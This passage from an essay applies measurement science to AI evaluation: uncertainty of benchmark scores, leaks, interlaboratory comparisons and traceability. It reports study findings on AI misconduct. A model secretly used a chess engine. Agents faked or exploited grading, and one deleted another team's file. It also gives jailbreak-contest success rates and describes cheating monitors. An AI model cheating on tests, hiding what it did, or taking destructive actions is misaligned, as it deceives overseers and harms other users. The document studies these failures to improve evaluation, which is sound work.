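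No test can settle whether advice is dangerous the way a biopsy can settle a diagnosis, so the top dataset would have to rest on a convention, such as the majority verdict of a panel chosen by a published procedure. Such a dataset could still be useful, as the World Health Organization's units for vaccines are, because every laboratory could check its grader against the same labels. But a government could also give a dataset this status simply because a national institute owns it. To judge whether the status is deserved, other countries would need to see how the institute chose the experts and how often they disagreed.

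A laboratory can use a set of graded answers to calibrate its grading, but even an excellent set can't show whether the laboratory chose representative questions or ran the chatbot with the right settings.

### Leaks, training to the test and saturation

Test designers can check whether a public test's questions have leaked into a model's training data by comparing the model's scores on the test with its scores on new questions of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) did this with new problems that matched a popular public set in style and difficulty. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce the public problems word for word also tended to have larger drops. The comparison works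 only if the new questions are as hard as the public ones, so designers should check that people find them equally hard.

A suspiciously high score can be another sign. If 6% of the answers in a key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly should score about 94%. A system that scores 98% has matched many of the key's mistakes, perhaps because the key was in its training data.

Developers can also train to the test without seeing any of its questions. They might train a model on thousands of similar questions or keep whichever version scores best. This may improve real ability, but the gain is often narrower than one would infer from the score. A narrow gain is evident when a model improves on one benchmark but not on other tests of the same concept, or loses its advantage when the format changes from multiple choice to free text.

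A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. AI benchmarks stop being useful quickly, whereas weights for checking scales can stay useful for decades. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the firm's current index and fourteen "legacy" ones. The legacy list includes MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and the original Humanity's Last Exam, all of which were hard for leading models not long ago. Several of them were probably retired because they were saturated.

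Designers usually respond with harder questions. Steunebrink argues that tasks for agents should sit at the edge of what current systems can do. This makes sense for comparing the best models, but it would bias an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. If the designers of the medicines test kept only questions that today's chatbots get wrong, the rate of dangerous answers might rise from 3% to 40% without any change in the risk to users. When a test checks a safety requirement, the regulator may hope that nearly every system passes. The test needs enough questions to detect rare failures, but they don't have to be unusually hard.

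Keeping questions secret slows leaks. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation programme, which tests volunteers' models on hidden data in an isolated environment, using the same metrics and scoring for everyone. It will begin with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Isolation is valuable because a laboratory that sends secret questions to a developer's own servers reveals them to the developer and then depends on the developer's promise not to keep them.

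Keeping a test secret also makes its bad questions harder to find. Gema and colleagues could count the errors in MMLU because anyone could read it. A developer that fails a secret test can't tell whether its product or the answer key was at fault, and patients can't object to a definition of "dangerous" that they never see applied. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's AI safety institute favours as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and methods, except for material that could help an attacker or contaminate the test.

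A custodian can reduce the conflict by releasing questions after use. With a bank of 3,000 questions, it could use 500 a year for six years and publish each set after that year's testing. Outsiders would find some mistakes, and the custodian would have to correct the affected results. If 10 of the 500 reference answers were wrong, a system's score could change by as much as 2 percentage points, which could reverse the result for a company that had passed or failed by one point.

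## Stating the uncertainty of a result

Suppose a chatbot answers 500 questions about medicines and the graders accept 460 of its answers, a score of 92%. This score is only an indication, like the 1,004 g on the shop scale's display. To turn it into a measurement result, the laboratory has to correct it for any known errors and state how far off the corrected value could still be.

Physicists and chemists follow the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), the subtitle of JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). It took them a long time to agree on the rules. In the late 1970s BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories, and 21 had replied by early 1979. Almost all wanted a common procedure but disagreed on what it should be, and the guide first appeared only in the 1990s.

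### Five sources of uncertainty

The laboratory could have got a different score by choosing 500 other questions or by asking the same 500 again. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistics library for AI evaluations, one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

The wording of a prompt can change a result greatly. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model plays chess against a strong program. The prompt told the model that the test was about "your ability" to play. Astra consulted a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, and Astra didn't use the engine in any of five games. The original result could be reported as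 a cheating rate of 100% or as a misunderstanding of the phrase "your ability".

The grader also adds uncertainty, because the laboratory knows the grader's error rates only from a sample. The last source is definitional uncertainty, which here comes from the choice between a strict and a lenient reading of "acceptable".

GUM sorts uncertainties by how a laboratory evaluates them, whatever their cause. A Type A evaluation uses statistics from repeated observations, such as the spread of scores over several runs. A Type B evaluation uses anything else, such as a calibration certificate, older data or an expert's judgement. Both give a standard uncertainty, and the laboratory combines independent ones by the root-sum-of-squares rule used for the chain of weights.

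### How many independent questions?

If the 500 questions are independent, the standard uncertainty of the score is

√(0.92 × 0.08/500) = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 92% ± 2.4 points. Halving that interval would take four times as many questions.

Test questions often come in groups, though, such as ten questions about the same drug. One mistake can spoil several of them, so ten such answers contain less information than ten unrelated ones. For groups of equal size *m*, with a correlation *ρ* between answers in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of

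1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

When questions come in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the variance of the score increases by a factor of 3.7. The interval widens by the square root of that factor, to ± 4.6 points. The 500 questions give about the same precision as 135 independent ones.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula that does not require the laboratory to guess the correlation. For every pair of questions in the same group, it multiplies the two scores' distances from the average. If the chatbot tends to do well on both or badly on both, these products are mostly positive. The formula then divides the sum of the products by the square of the number of questions and adds the result to the ordinary variance.

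Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, applied the formula to real results. On MGSM, a test of 250 school mathematics problems, each given in ten languages, the standard uncertainty rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. That is a factor of 1.88, very close to the 1.92 in the invented example. The factor was 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but only 1.10 on another reading test. A laboratory therefore has to calculate the factor for each test.

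The previous section described a test with ten sentence templates and fifty drug names in each. With the same correlation of 0.3, its 500 questions would give only as much information as 32 independent ones, and the interval would be ± 9.4 points. Even that interval would be unreliable, because ten templates are too few to show how much results vary between templates.

### This benchmark, or questions like it

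These intervals treat the 500 questions as a sample from a larger population. Someone who cares only about these particular questions needs a different calculation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) formalizes this distinction. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

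The difference is easiest to see by splitting the variance, as Miller does. Part of it comes from differences between questions, because a system finds some easier than others. The rest comes from inconsistency on the same question. If the laboratory asks each of *n* questions *K* times, the variance of the average score is

(variance between questions + variance within a question/*K*)/*n*

The uncertainty of generalized accuracy includes both the differences between questions and the inconsistency, while that of benchmark accuracy includes only the inconsistency because the questions are fixed. Suppose the questions are independent and the differences between them account for three quarters of the variance in the 92% score. The 95% intervals are then as follows.

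| Measurand | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ± 1.2 points | ± 0.5 points |
| Generalized accuracy | ± 2.4 points | ± 2.1 points |

Running a benchmark five times makes the score on its fixed questions much more precise but barely reduces the uncertainty about performance on other questions. A developer checking whether an update changed performance on a fixed test can use the narrow interval, which covers only variation between runs. A hospital needs the wider interval, which also covers variation between questions, because its patients will ask their own. If an evaluator publishes "92% ± 0.5" without naming the measurand, the hospital may use the narrow interval by mistake.

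Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the inconsistency in a model's answers. Suppose a model's chances of answering each true/false question correctly are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. At temperature zero, it will always be right on a question it used to get right 60% of the time and always wrong on one it used to get right 40% of the time. This removes the inconsistency but triples the variance between questions, which repeating the run can't reduce. The change can also shift the average score, and the laboratory is no longer testing the product as people use it.

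### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that is well established in other fields but uncommon in AI testing. In its simplest textbook form for right-or-wrong answers, the equation is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

Here *p* is the chance that a particular AI system answers a particular question correctly on one attempt. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, whereas *p* must be between 0 and 1. The system's ability is *a*, and the question's difficulty is *d*. "Mixed" means that the right side has both fixed and random quantities. Each system's ability is fixed but unknown, while the difficulties are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*.

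A system with *a* = 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty. If the questions have *σ* = 1.5, its chance is 97% on a question one standard deviation easier and 62% on one a standard deviation harder. Its generalized accuracy, the average over all difficulties, is about 81%. This is below 88% because hard questions lower the average by more than easy ones raise it.

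The method rests on several assumptions. The benchmark's questions must resemble a random sample from the wider population, and their difficulties must roughly follow a normal curve. Attempts at the same question must be independent after accounting for ability and difficulty. The simple form above also assumes that a question is equally difficult for every system, which is false if one developer's training data included the answer. Questions that come in groups need an extra term for the group. Simple averages need fewer assumptions, but they still depend on the one about sampling, and few benchmark designers choose their questions at random.

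Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, the post announcing the work, compares the intervals for GPQA-Diamond. For generalized accuracy, the simple average over questions gave the widest intervals, averaging over repeated attempts gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest, though the estimated accuracies were similar. For benchmark accuracy, the usual formula gave intervals that were much too wide because it counted variation between questions even though the questions were fixed. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

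The difficulty estimates also showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates. Perhaps different things are hard for people and models, or perhaps the labels were wrong even for people. A laboratory that uses such labels to balance its test may therefore not balance its difficulty for the system being tested.

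Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks show why the variance split is useful. A set of models scored about 83% on both. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. When judging whether arguments are logically valid, they were less consistent on each question, and their scores varied less between questions. A laboratory with money for more answers should spend it on new problems for the table task, but repeated attempts would help more for the logic task.

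The mixed model's narrower interval is an improvement only if the model's assumptions are roughly right. The model offers some ways to check them, and any faults these checks reveal may point to bad questions. A company could also try several statistical models and publish the most flattering result, so a regulator should choose the analysis before anyone sees the scores and ask for the simpler grouped interval as well.

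Comparing two systems question by question can reduce the uncertainty in the difference between their scores. Suppose one chatbot gets 460 of 500 questions right (92%) and a second gets 450 of the same questions right (90%). Treating the scores as separate samples gives a difference of 2 ± 3.5 points, which could easily be chance. But if both chatbots got 445 questions right, only the first got another 15 right, and only the second got another 5 right, a question-by-question comparison gives 2 ± 1.7 points, assuming the questions are independent. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it needs no extra testing. It requires both chatbots' individual answers, however, and developers often publish only totals.

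### An uncertainty budget

Metrologists list the contributions to a result's uncertainty in a table called an uncertainty budget. The budget below is an invented example for the 92% score, treated as an estimate of generalized accuracy over reasonable wordings of the prompt. For simplicity, the grader's two kinds of error cancel out in this example, so the score needs no correction.

| Source | How the laboratory evaluates it | Type | Standard uncertainty (points) |
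|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and runs | Formula for grouped questions | A | 2.3 |
| Prompt wording | Spread of scores over several wordings, beyond chance | A | 1.0 |
| Grader | Comparison with a sample that pharmacists graded | A | 1.2 |
| Definition | Experts judge that unclear cases could move the score by up to 1.5 either way | B | 0.9 |
| Combined | Root of the sum of squares | | 2.9 |

The Type B figure is 1.5 divided by √3, the usual conversion when every value within the limits seems equally likely. Doubling the combined figure gives a result of 92% ± 6 points, with about 95% coverage. An evaluator who used only the formula for independent questions would have published ± 2.4 points. The report should state the measurand, the system's version and the number of groups beside the result.

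The laboratory can also use the uncertainty budget to decide where to spend its money. Doubling the number of question groups would reduce the total uncertainty to ± 4.9 points, while a perfect grader would reduce it only to ± 5.4 points.

Two parts of this method transfer badly from physics. Adding squares assumes that the contributions are independent, but they may not be. For example, a terse prompt can produce short answers that the grader also misjudges. The line for the definition also works only for small ambiguities. If doctors and patients disagree about what "acceptable" means, and their interpretations give 95% and 85%, the report should state both results, because averaging them to 90% ± 5 would treat a disagreement about values as noise.

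### No failures in 1,000 trials

When a test finds no failures, the ordinary formula gives an uncertainty of zero, even though the system may still fail sometimes. A better method is to find the highest true failure rate *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The chance of no failures in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 0.3%, the upper bound at 95% confidence. This bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

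A chatbot that answers 200,000 questions a day could therefore pass a test of 1,000 trials with no failures and still give 600 bad answers daily. To show that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, a laboratory would need about 300,000 trials with no failures. Grouped trials also provide less evidence. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 trials are equivalent to about 270 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 1.1%. If the trials are independent but the grader misses one failure in five, the bound is about 0.37%. Hoang's five games without the chess engine are compatible with a rate of up to 45%, though even that is well below the original 20 out of 20.

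All of this assumes that future inputs come from the same population as the test inputs, but an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random. If one phrase in a billion makes a chatbot explain how to poison someone, a random test will almost certainly miss it, and the failure rate for ordinary users will be tiny. But an attacker who finds the phrase can use it every time and post it online.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, reports on a public contest in November 2026 in which people tried to break through models' safeguards. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. That rate is an average over very unequal attackers, since only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged more than 130 successes each. Many of the others may have given up early,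 but skill and the reuse of working attacks probably explain much of the difference.

The hardest model to break failed in 0.3% of attempts, which equals the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 trials without a failure. A rate that low may be tolerable for random questions from ordinary users, but an attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. For security, a more useful measurand would be the time, money or number of attempts that attackers of a stated skill need to succeed.

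### Average and dependable performance

An average can hide how often a system fails, even for ordinary users. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

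The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues at Google then calculated the chance that a model gets all 16 tries right, with four tries at each of the four variants. For the same five models, that chance averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

One wrong answer can lower a score sharply under this rule. For example, a model might answer three variants correctly in all six tries and the fourth in five of six. It would have 23 of 24 answers right, or 96%, but the family would score 33%, because only a third of the ways to pick four of the fourth variant's six tries avoid the wrong answer.

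If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would answer 16 questions in a row correctly only 61% of the time. The leading models did much better because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

The choice of measurand has a large effect on comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strict score. Counting refusals as failures lowered the Opus score by 4.4 points, which explains part of the second gap. Settings also mattered, since Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.1% with low reasoning effort and 80.5% with high. The strict score's requirement of 16 correct answers in a row is a convention, and requiring 100 would lower every imperfect score. A claim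 of "dependable" performance should therefore state how many tries it covers.

Kelly and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole families, which allows for the correlation between variants. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 97.8% on single tries had an interval of ± 1.5 points, which would have been ± 1.2 if the 544 questions had been independent. The strict scores have much wider intervals because there are only 136 families. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% ± 4.3 and GPT-6.2 Sol 86.9% ± 5.2, so the totals alone can't show which is more dependable, though a family-by-family comparison might. All five leading models got at least one of the 16 tries right in essentially every family, but even that 100% has a lower bound of 97.3%.

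These figures are failure rates for easy questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, not for easy questions in general, because the designers kept only those questions. Another model graded the answers. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and rated about 3% of them as possibly acceptable, but that check can't reveal wrong answers that the grader had passed.

### What counts as one observation

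Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In early December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of 20 models, at 0.8%. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using.

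The uncertainty of the 0.8% depends on whether the sample is taken to consist of runs, scenarios or environments. Repeating the storage task 1,000 times would show very precisely how often the agent deletes that file, but not whether it also fakes test results. For a buyer whose tasks are not on Gray Swan's list, the number of scenarios matters more than the number of runs, and 25 scenarios is a small sample.

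An average of 0.8% could mean that the agent cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Gray Swan publishes the detail for each environment, which a buyer should check because the second pattern is harmless to most users but serious for anyone whose work resembles that scenario. If an agent ever cheats in just one of 25 randomly chosen scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such scenarios in which it sometimes cheats is 0.1% to 20%.

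The published intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a rate of 4.1% with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. This evidence doesn't justify ranking GPT-6.2 Astra above GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%), because the gap of 0.3 points could come from one extra instance of cheating in 13 runs of a single scenario. The gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios instead of drawing them at random from real work, so how well any of these rates apply in an office is a matter of judgement.

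### Errors outside the interval

A statistical interval describes how much a score would vary if the laboratory repeated the same kind of test. It doesn't include errors that every repetition would share, and adding questions narrows the interval without removing those errors. Suppose a chatbot's true accuracy is 90%, but leaked questions raise its score to 92%. With 500 independent questions, the 95% interval runs from 89.6% to 94.4% and includes the true accuracy, but with 50,000 it runs from 91.8% to 92.2% and no longer does.

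Such errors are common enough to worry about. CAISI searched the logs of its agent evaluations and found several cases in which agents had obtained solutions or exploited the grading. Instructions not to cheat help only partly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the strictest warnings cut the cheating rate in one set of cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5%. A cheating rate measured under one set of instructions may therefore not hold under another, however many runs it comes from.

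Other gaps are harder to quantify. An interval can't show whether the test has construct validity or how many unpublished tests came out worse. Disagreement between laboratories can expose some errors that affect all of one laboratory's results, but not errors that every laboratory shares.

Sometimes an evaluator knows the direction of an error but not its size. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in agents' records. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against known examples of cheating, but it may still miss some cases. AISI therefore presents its cheating rates as lower bounds. A symmetrical ± would wrongly suggest that the true rate was as likely to be below the reported rate as above it.

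## Comparing results between laboratories and tracing them to a reference

Comparing results between laboratories can reveal errors that a laboratory's own uncertainty interval does not include, such as software that misreads the way a chatbot formats its answers. National metrology institutes regularly compare their measurements for this reason, and they need good results before other countries will accept their calibrations.

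AI testers have done little to compare results between laboratories or trace them to a reference. In *Metrology for AI* (2019), Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo complained that researchers often compare two systems without reporting whether the test is precise enough to detect the difference between them. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still found "little in the way of metrology" in AI evaluation.

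### Testing whether two laboratories agree

A comparison needs a common item, a common protocol and independent results. When laboratories compare weighings, a coordinator sends the same weight to each of them and measures it again at the end to check that it hasn't changed. For AI, the common item could be an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, so that every laboratory starts with an identical copy. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the coordinator should test it at the start and end of the comparison, since the developer may change it in between. To keep the results independent, each laboratory submits its result and uncertainty before it sees anyone else's.

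The coordinator can then calculate a score for each pair of laboratories:

E = (x₁ − x₂)/√(U₁² + U₂²)

Two laboratories' results can be compared by calculating E = (x₁ − x₂)/√(U₁² + U₂²), where x₁ and x₂ are the results and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties, which are twice the standard uncertainties. Suppose one laboratory finds that a chatbot gives dangerous answers 6.0% of the time (U = 1.5 percentage points) and another finds 9.0% (U = 2.0 percentage points). The difference is −3.0 and the square root is 2.5, so E is −1.2. The sign only shows which result is higher, and the usual limit for the magnitude is 1, so these laboratories disagree by more than their stated uncertainties can explain.

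Even if both laboratories have stated their uncertainties correctly, the magnitude will exceed 1 by chance about 5% of the time. Ten laboratories form 45 pairs, so about two pairs would fail by chance alone.

E doesn't show which laboratory is wrong, or why. To find out, the laboratories can exchange transcripts. If the second laboratory grades the first one's transcripts and finds 9% of the answers dangerous, the gap comes from the grading. If it finds 6%, the gap probably comes from how they ran the chatbot.

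A laboratory can also pass by reporting a large uncertainty. If the second laboratory reported an uncertainty of 4.0 points instead of 2.0, the magnitude would fall to 0.7 without any improvement in its work. The coordinator therefore has to check that each uncertainty is small enough for the result to be useful.

The formula assumes that the two laboratories' errors are independent, which is often false in AI testing. If both use the same 500 questions, an unusually hard set raises both failure rates, so it can't explain a gap between them. Suppose the choice of questions accounts for 1.2 points of each expanded uncertainty. Removing that share by subtracting squares reduces the uncertainties to 0.9 and 1.6 points and raises the magnitude of E from 1.2 to 1.6. Shared errors can also create false agreement, since two laboratories that use the same overly strict grading model may get the same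 wrong answer.

With more than two laboratories, metrologists also estimate how much a result depends on who does the test. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the standard formula for this reproducibility variance:

S_R² = (variance of the laboratories' averages) + (1 − 1/n) × S_r²

S_r² is the repeatability variance, which measures the scatter when one laboratory repeats a test, and n is the number of repetitions. Suppose four laboratories each run a test five times and get average failure rates of 6%, 7%, 9% and 10%. The variance of those averages is 3.3. If the runs within each laboratory have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, S_R² is 3.3 + 0.8 = 4.1, and its square root is 2.0 percentage points. A buyer who sees one run from one laboratory should therefore allow for twice the scatter that the laboratory sees in its own repetitions.

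### Joint tests by government institutes

The closest AI has come to such comparisons is a series of three exercises by the government institutes that now form NAAIMES, which they founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The institutes ran them mainly to improve methods, so the reasons the scores differed matter more than the scores themselves.

| Exercise | Participants | Systems and tests | Who ran the systems |
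|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and multilingual questions | All three on mathematics and reading; the US on the multilingual test |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on safety in ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia also ran one language each |
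| 2025 | The same nine | AI agents on data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity | Mainly Singapore for leaks and fraud; Britain, the EU and Australia for cybersecurity |

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports each institute's scores from the first exercise. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's institute first scored 89.9%, while the US institute scored 96.4% ± 0.5 and the UK institute 94.8% ± 0.6. The teams compared code and transcripts and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

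Singapore AISI doesn't define the ± figures, but they match one standard uncertainty for GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. If the same formula applies to Singapore's scores, the magnitude of E between Singapore and the United States fell from about 3.4 to 0.1. Between Britain and the United States, it was still just over 1. This may understate the real disagreement, because all three teams used the same problems. The British team put different worked examples in its prompt, which may explain its lower score.

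Working together was a sensible way to find the error, but it means the corrected results are no longer independent. A team whose score stands out has a reason to look for mistakes, and may stop looking once its score matches the others. Having both of Singapore's scores on record is therefore useful. The teams also discussed registering their methods before testing.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent extra time improving the instructions, and obtained a score of 82.7 ± 0.3, against 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 ± 0.4 for Britain. If the ± figures are again standard uncertainties, E between the American and British results is 9.4. Such a value can arise without a mistake, because each team measured the model's performance with its own prompt. If these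 two teams had meant their results to hold for any reasonable prompt, each would have needed an expanded uncertainty of nearly 7 points for the results to agree.

The second exercise was better suited to studying graders. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and that Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. Japan and Australia ran independent tests to see whether the computing environment affected the results, but the main findings don't compare their scores with Singapore's.

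People and a grading model judged the same 400 Japanese answers from one of the tested models. The people marked 81 as unacceptable, and the grading model marked 41. A laboratory that used people would have reported a failure rate of 20%, and one that used the grading model would have reported 10%. With the usual allowance for sampling error in 400 answers, E would be about 2, even though both laboratories had judged the same answers.

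Human graders disagreed too. When answers accidentally repeated a secret password, the Chinese grader counted them as successful attacks, but the English grader did not. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese answers, found that one prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested misuse, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. Institutes can have good reason to grade answers to the same prompt differently, so a common protocol has to specify which country's law applies in cases like this.

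The third exercise, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, had much of what a proper comparison needs. For the cybersecurity part, the British, EU and Australian teams began with the same two models, the same two sets of tasks and the same settings. Each team then varied different settings. Success depended far more on which set of tasks the agents attempted than on the prompt or the removal of a single tool. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process made almost no difference.

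This design gave the teams information about more settings than any one team could have tested alone. But if only one team varies a setting, a change in the scores could come from the setting or from something peculiar to that team. The shared starting runs help separate the two, so publishing each team's results from those runs would be useful. Good records also matter. Seah and colleagues' detailed results show that Model E did worse at high temperatures while Model F was largely unaffected, but their list of key findings reverses the two models.

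The network took its present name in late 2025, around the time of a meeting in San Diego, and Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain became its coordinator. Its main product in 2026 is the July guidance on automated evaluations. Members also met in Seoul that month, and AISI says they will next work on further best practices, especially for agents. The network doesn't seem to have published a fourth joint test. National interests still play a role, since CAISI said in February that it would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science.

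Metrologists have some contact with this work. Agnès Delaborde of LNE, the French metrology laboratory, contributed to the second and third exercises. She also spoke about controlling generative AI through metrology at a meeting of national metrology institute directors, described in BIPM's *NMI Directors’ Workshop Highlights AI as a Key Topic for Metrology* (2024).

### References that rest on agreement

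Laboratories that agree with each other may still all be wrong. In physical metrology, a chain of calibrations connects their results to a reference outside the group, usually an SI unit. A few AI properties, such as energy per request and the accuracy of tumour diagnoses, can also have an outside reference. For dangerous advice or fairness, the reference would have to be something that people have agreed on.

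Metrologists already use references of this kind. In the Rockwell C test for the hardness of steel, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with specified forces. The hardness is 100 minus one for every 0.002 mm of depth that remains, so a dent of 0.08 mm gives a value of 60. The forces and the depth trace to SI units, but "60" has no meaning apart from the procedure. Another common method, Vickers, uses a pyramid and a different formula. Engineers use tables to convert between the two, but no exact rule works for every metal. If China and the United States adopted different procedures for measuring dangerous advice, their results might be just as hard to convert.

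For some biological substances, the reference is a material. In 2020 the World Health Organization adopted pooled plasma from people who had recovered from Covid-19 as a standard for antibodies. It chose 1,000 International Units per millilitre as the standard's strength because no one could weigh the mixture of antibodies that blocks the virus. Suppose one laboratory's test reads 200 for the standard and 400 for a patient, while another's reads 800 and 1,600. The raw readings differ by a factor of four, but both laboratories find the patient's sample twice as strong as the standard and report 2,000 units.

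An open-weight chatbot could play the same role in AI testing. The laboratories that found failure rates of 6.0% and 9.0% might also test this reference chatbot and get 4.0% and 6.0%. Both would then find that the new chatbot fails 1.5 times as often as the reference. If a custodian had set the reference chatbot's rate at 5.0% by convention, both would report 7.5% for the new chatbot.

This correction makes the result less certain, because the reference reading has its own uncertainty. If the first laboratory's 4.0% has an expanded uncertainty of 1.2 points, its corrected result is 7.5% ± 2.9 points. Testing the reference chatbot on many more questions would reduce the added uncertainty.

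The correction also works only if a strict laboratory is equally strict with both chatbots. A grader may treat the short, clumsy answers of an old reference chatbot differently from the long, fluent answers of a new one. This is the commutability problem again, and it would get worse as chatbots changed. The custodian would have to replace the reference from time to time and calibrate each new one against the last, as the World Health Organization does when a biological standard runs low. The old model's files wouldn't decay, but according to the pilot exercise, hardware and numerical precision can change a model's results, so the custodian would have to specify those too.

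### Whether to call this traceability

There is a good case that AI results about values can be traced only to a reference set by convention, and that this is enough to count as traceability. People decide what counts as harm, so better instruments will not supply a natural unit for it. OIML's glossary allows the reference for a traceable result to be the definition of a unit, a measurement procedure or a measurement standard. If the reference is a set of graded answers or a chatbot, a custodian could provide the documented chain that the glossary requires. Doctors prescribe insulin in International Units, which rest on a convention, so such units can be reliable enough for decisions about people's health.

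The objection to calling AI test results "traceable" is that the word suggests the authority of a physical measurement. A hospital manager who reads that a chatbot's failure rate is "traceable to the national standard" may think that someone has measured the danger to patients as reliably as the mass of a tablet, when the rate would be traceable only to the verdicts of a panel. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes safety scores as a "proxy of a proxy", since designers first reduce safety to a set of prompts and then reduce the answers to a number. It argues that these numbers fail to track real harm unless someone calibrates them against outcomes in the field. Few benchmarks attempt this, but MEDFAIR is an exception and links fairness measures to established measures of clinical performance.

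Engineers also know from long experience how steel with a hardness of 60 wears, and doctors know what ten units of insulin do to blood sugar. A developer can change a model's results by training it on the reference, whereas publishing a hardness test doesn't change how steel behaves. White and colleagues quote an older NIST definition under which traceability exists only when "scientifically rigorous evidence is collected on a continuing basis". A reference dataset that an institute certifies once and leaves alone would not meet that condition. VSL's *Metrology as a cornerstone for trustworthy AI* (2026), from the Dutch metrology institute, also calls for AI evaluation that goes beyond a one-off calibration.

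The objection is strong against the word "traceable" on its own, but weaker against a claim that names its reference. If the hospital reads "traceable to the 2026 pharmacists' panel, version 3, with an expanded uncertainty of 2.9 points", it knows it can compare this result with others that use the same panel. Whether those results predict injuries is a question of validity. Hospitals could investigate it by checking whether chatbots with higher failure rates cause more incidents. An institute shouldn't use even the longer phrase until several laboratories have tested the reference and agreed within their uncertainties. By that standard, no measurement of an AI system's values seems to be traceable yet.

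### Joining tests into a scale that lasts

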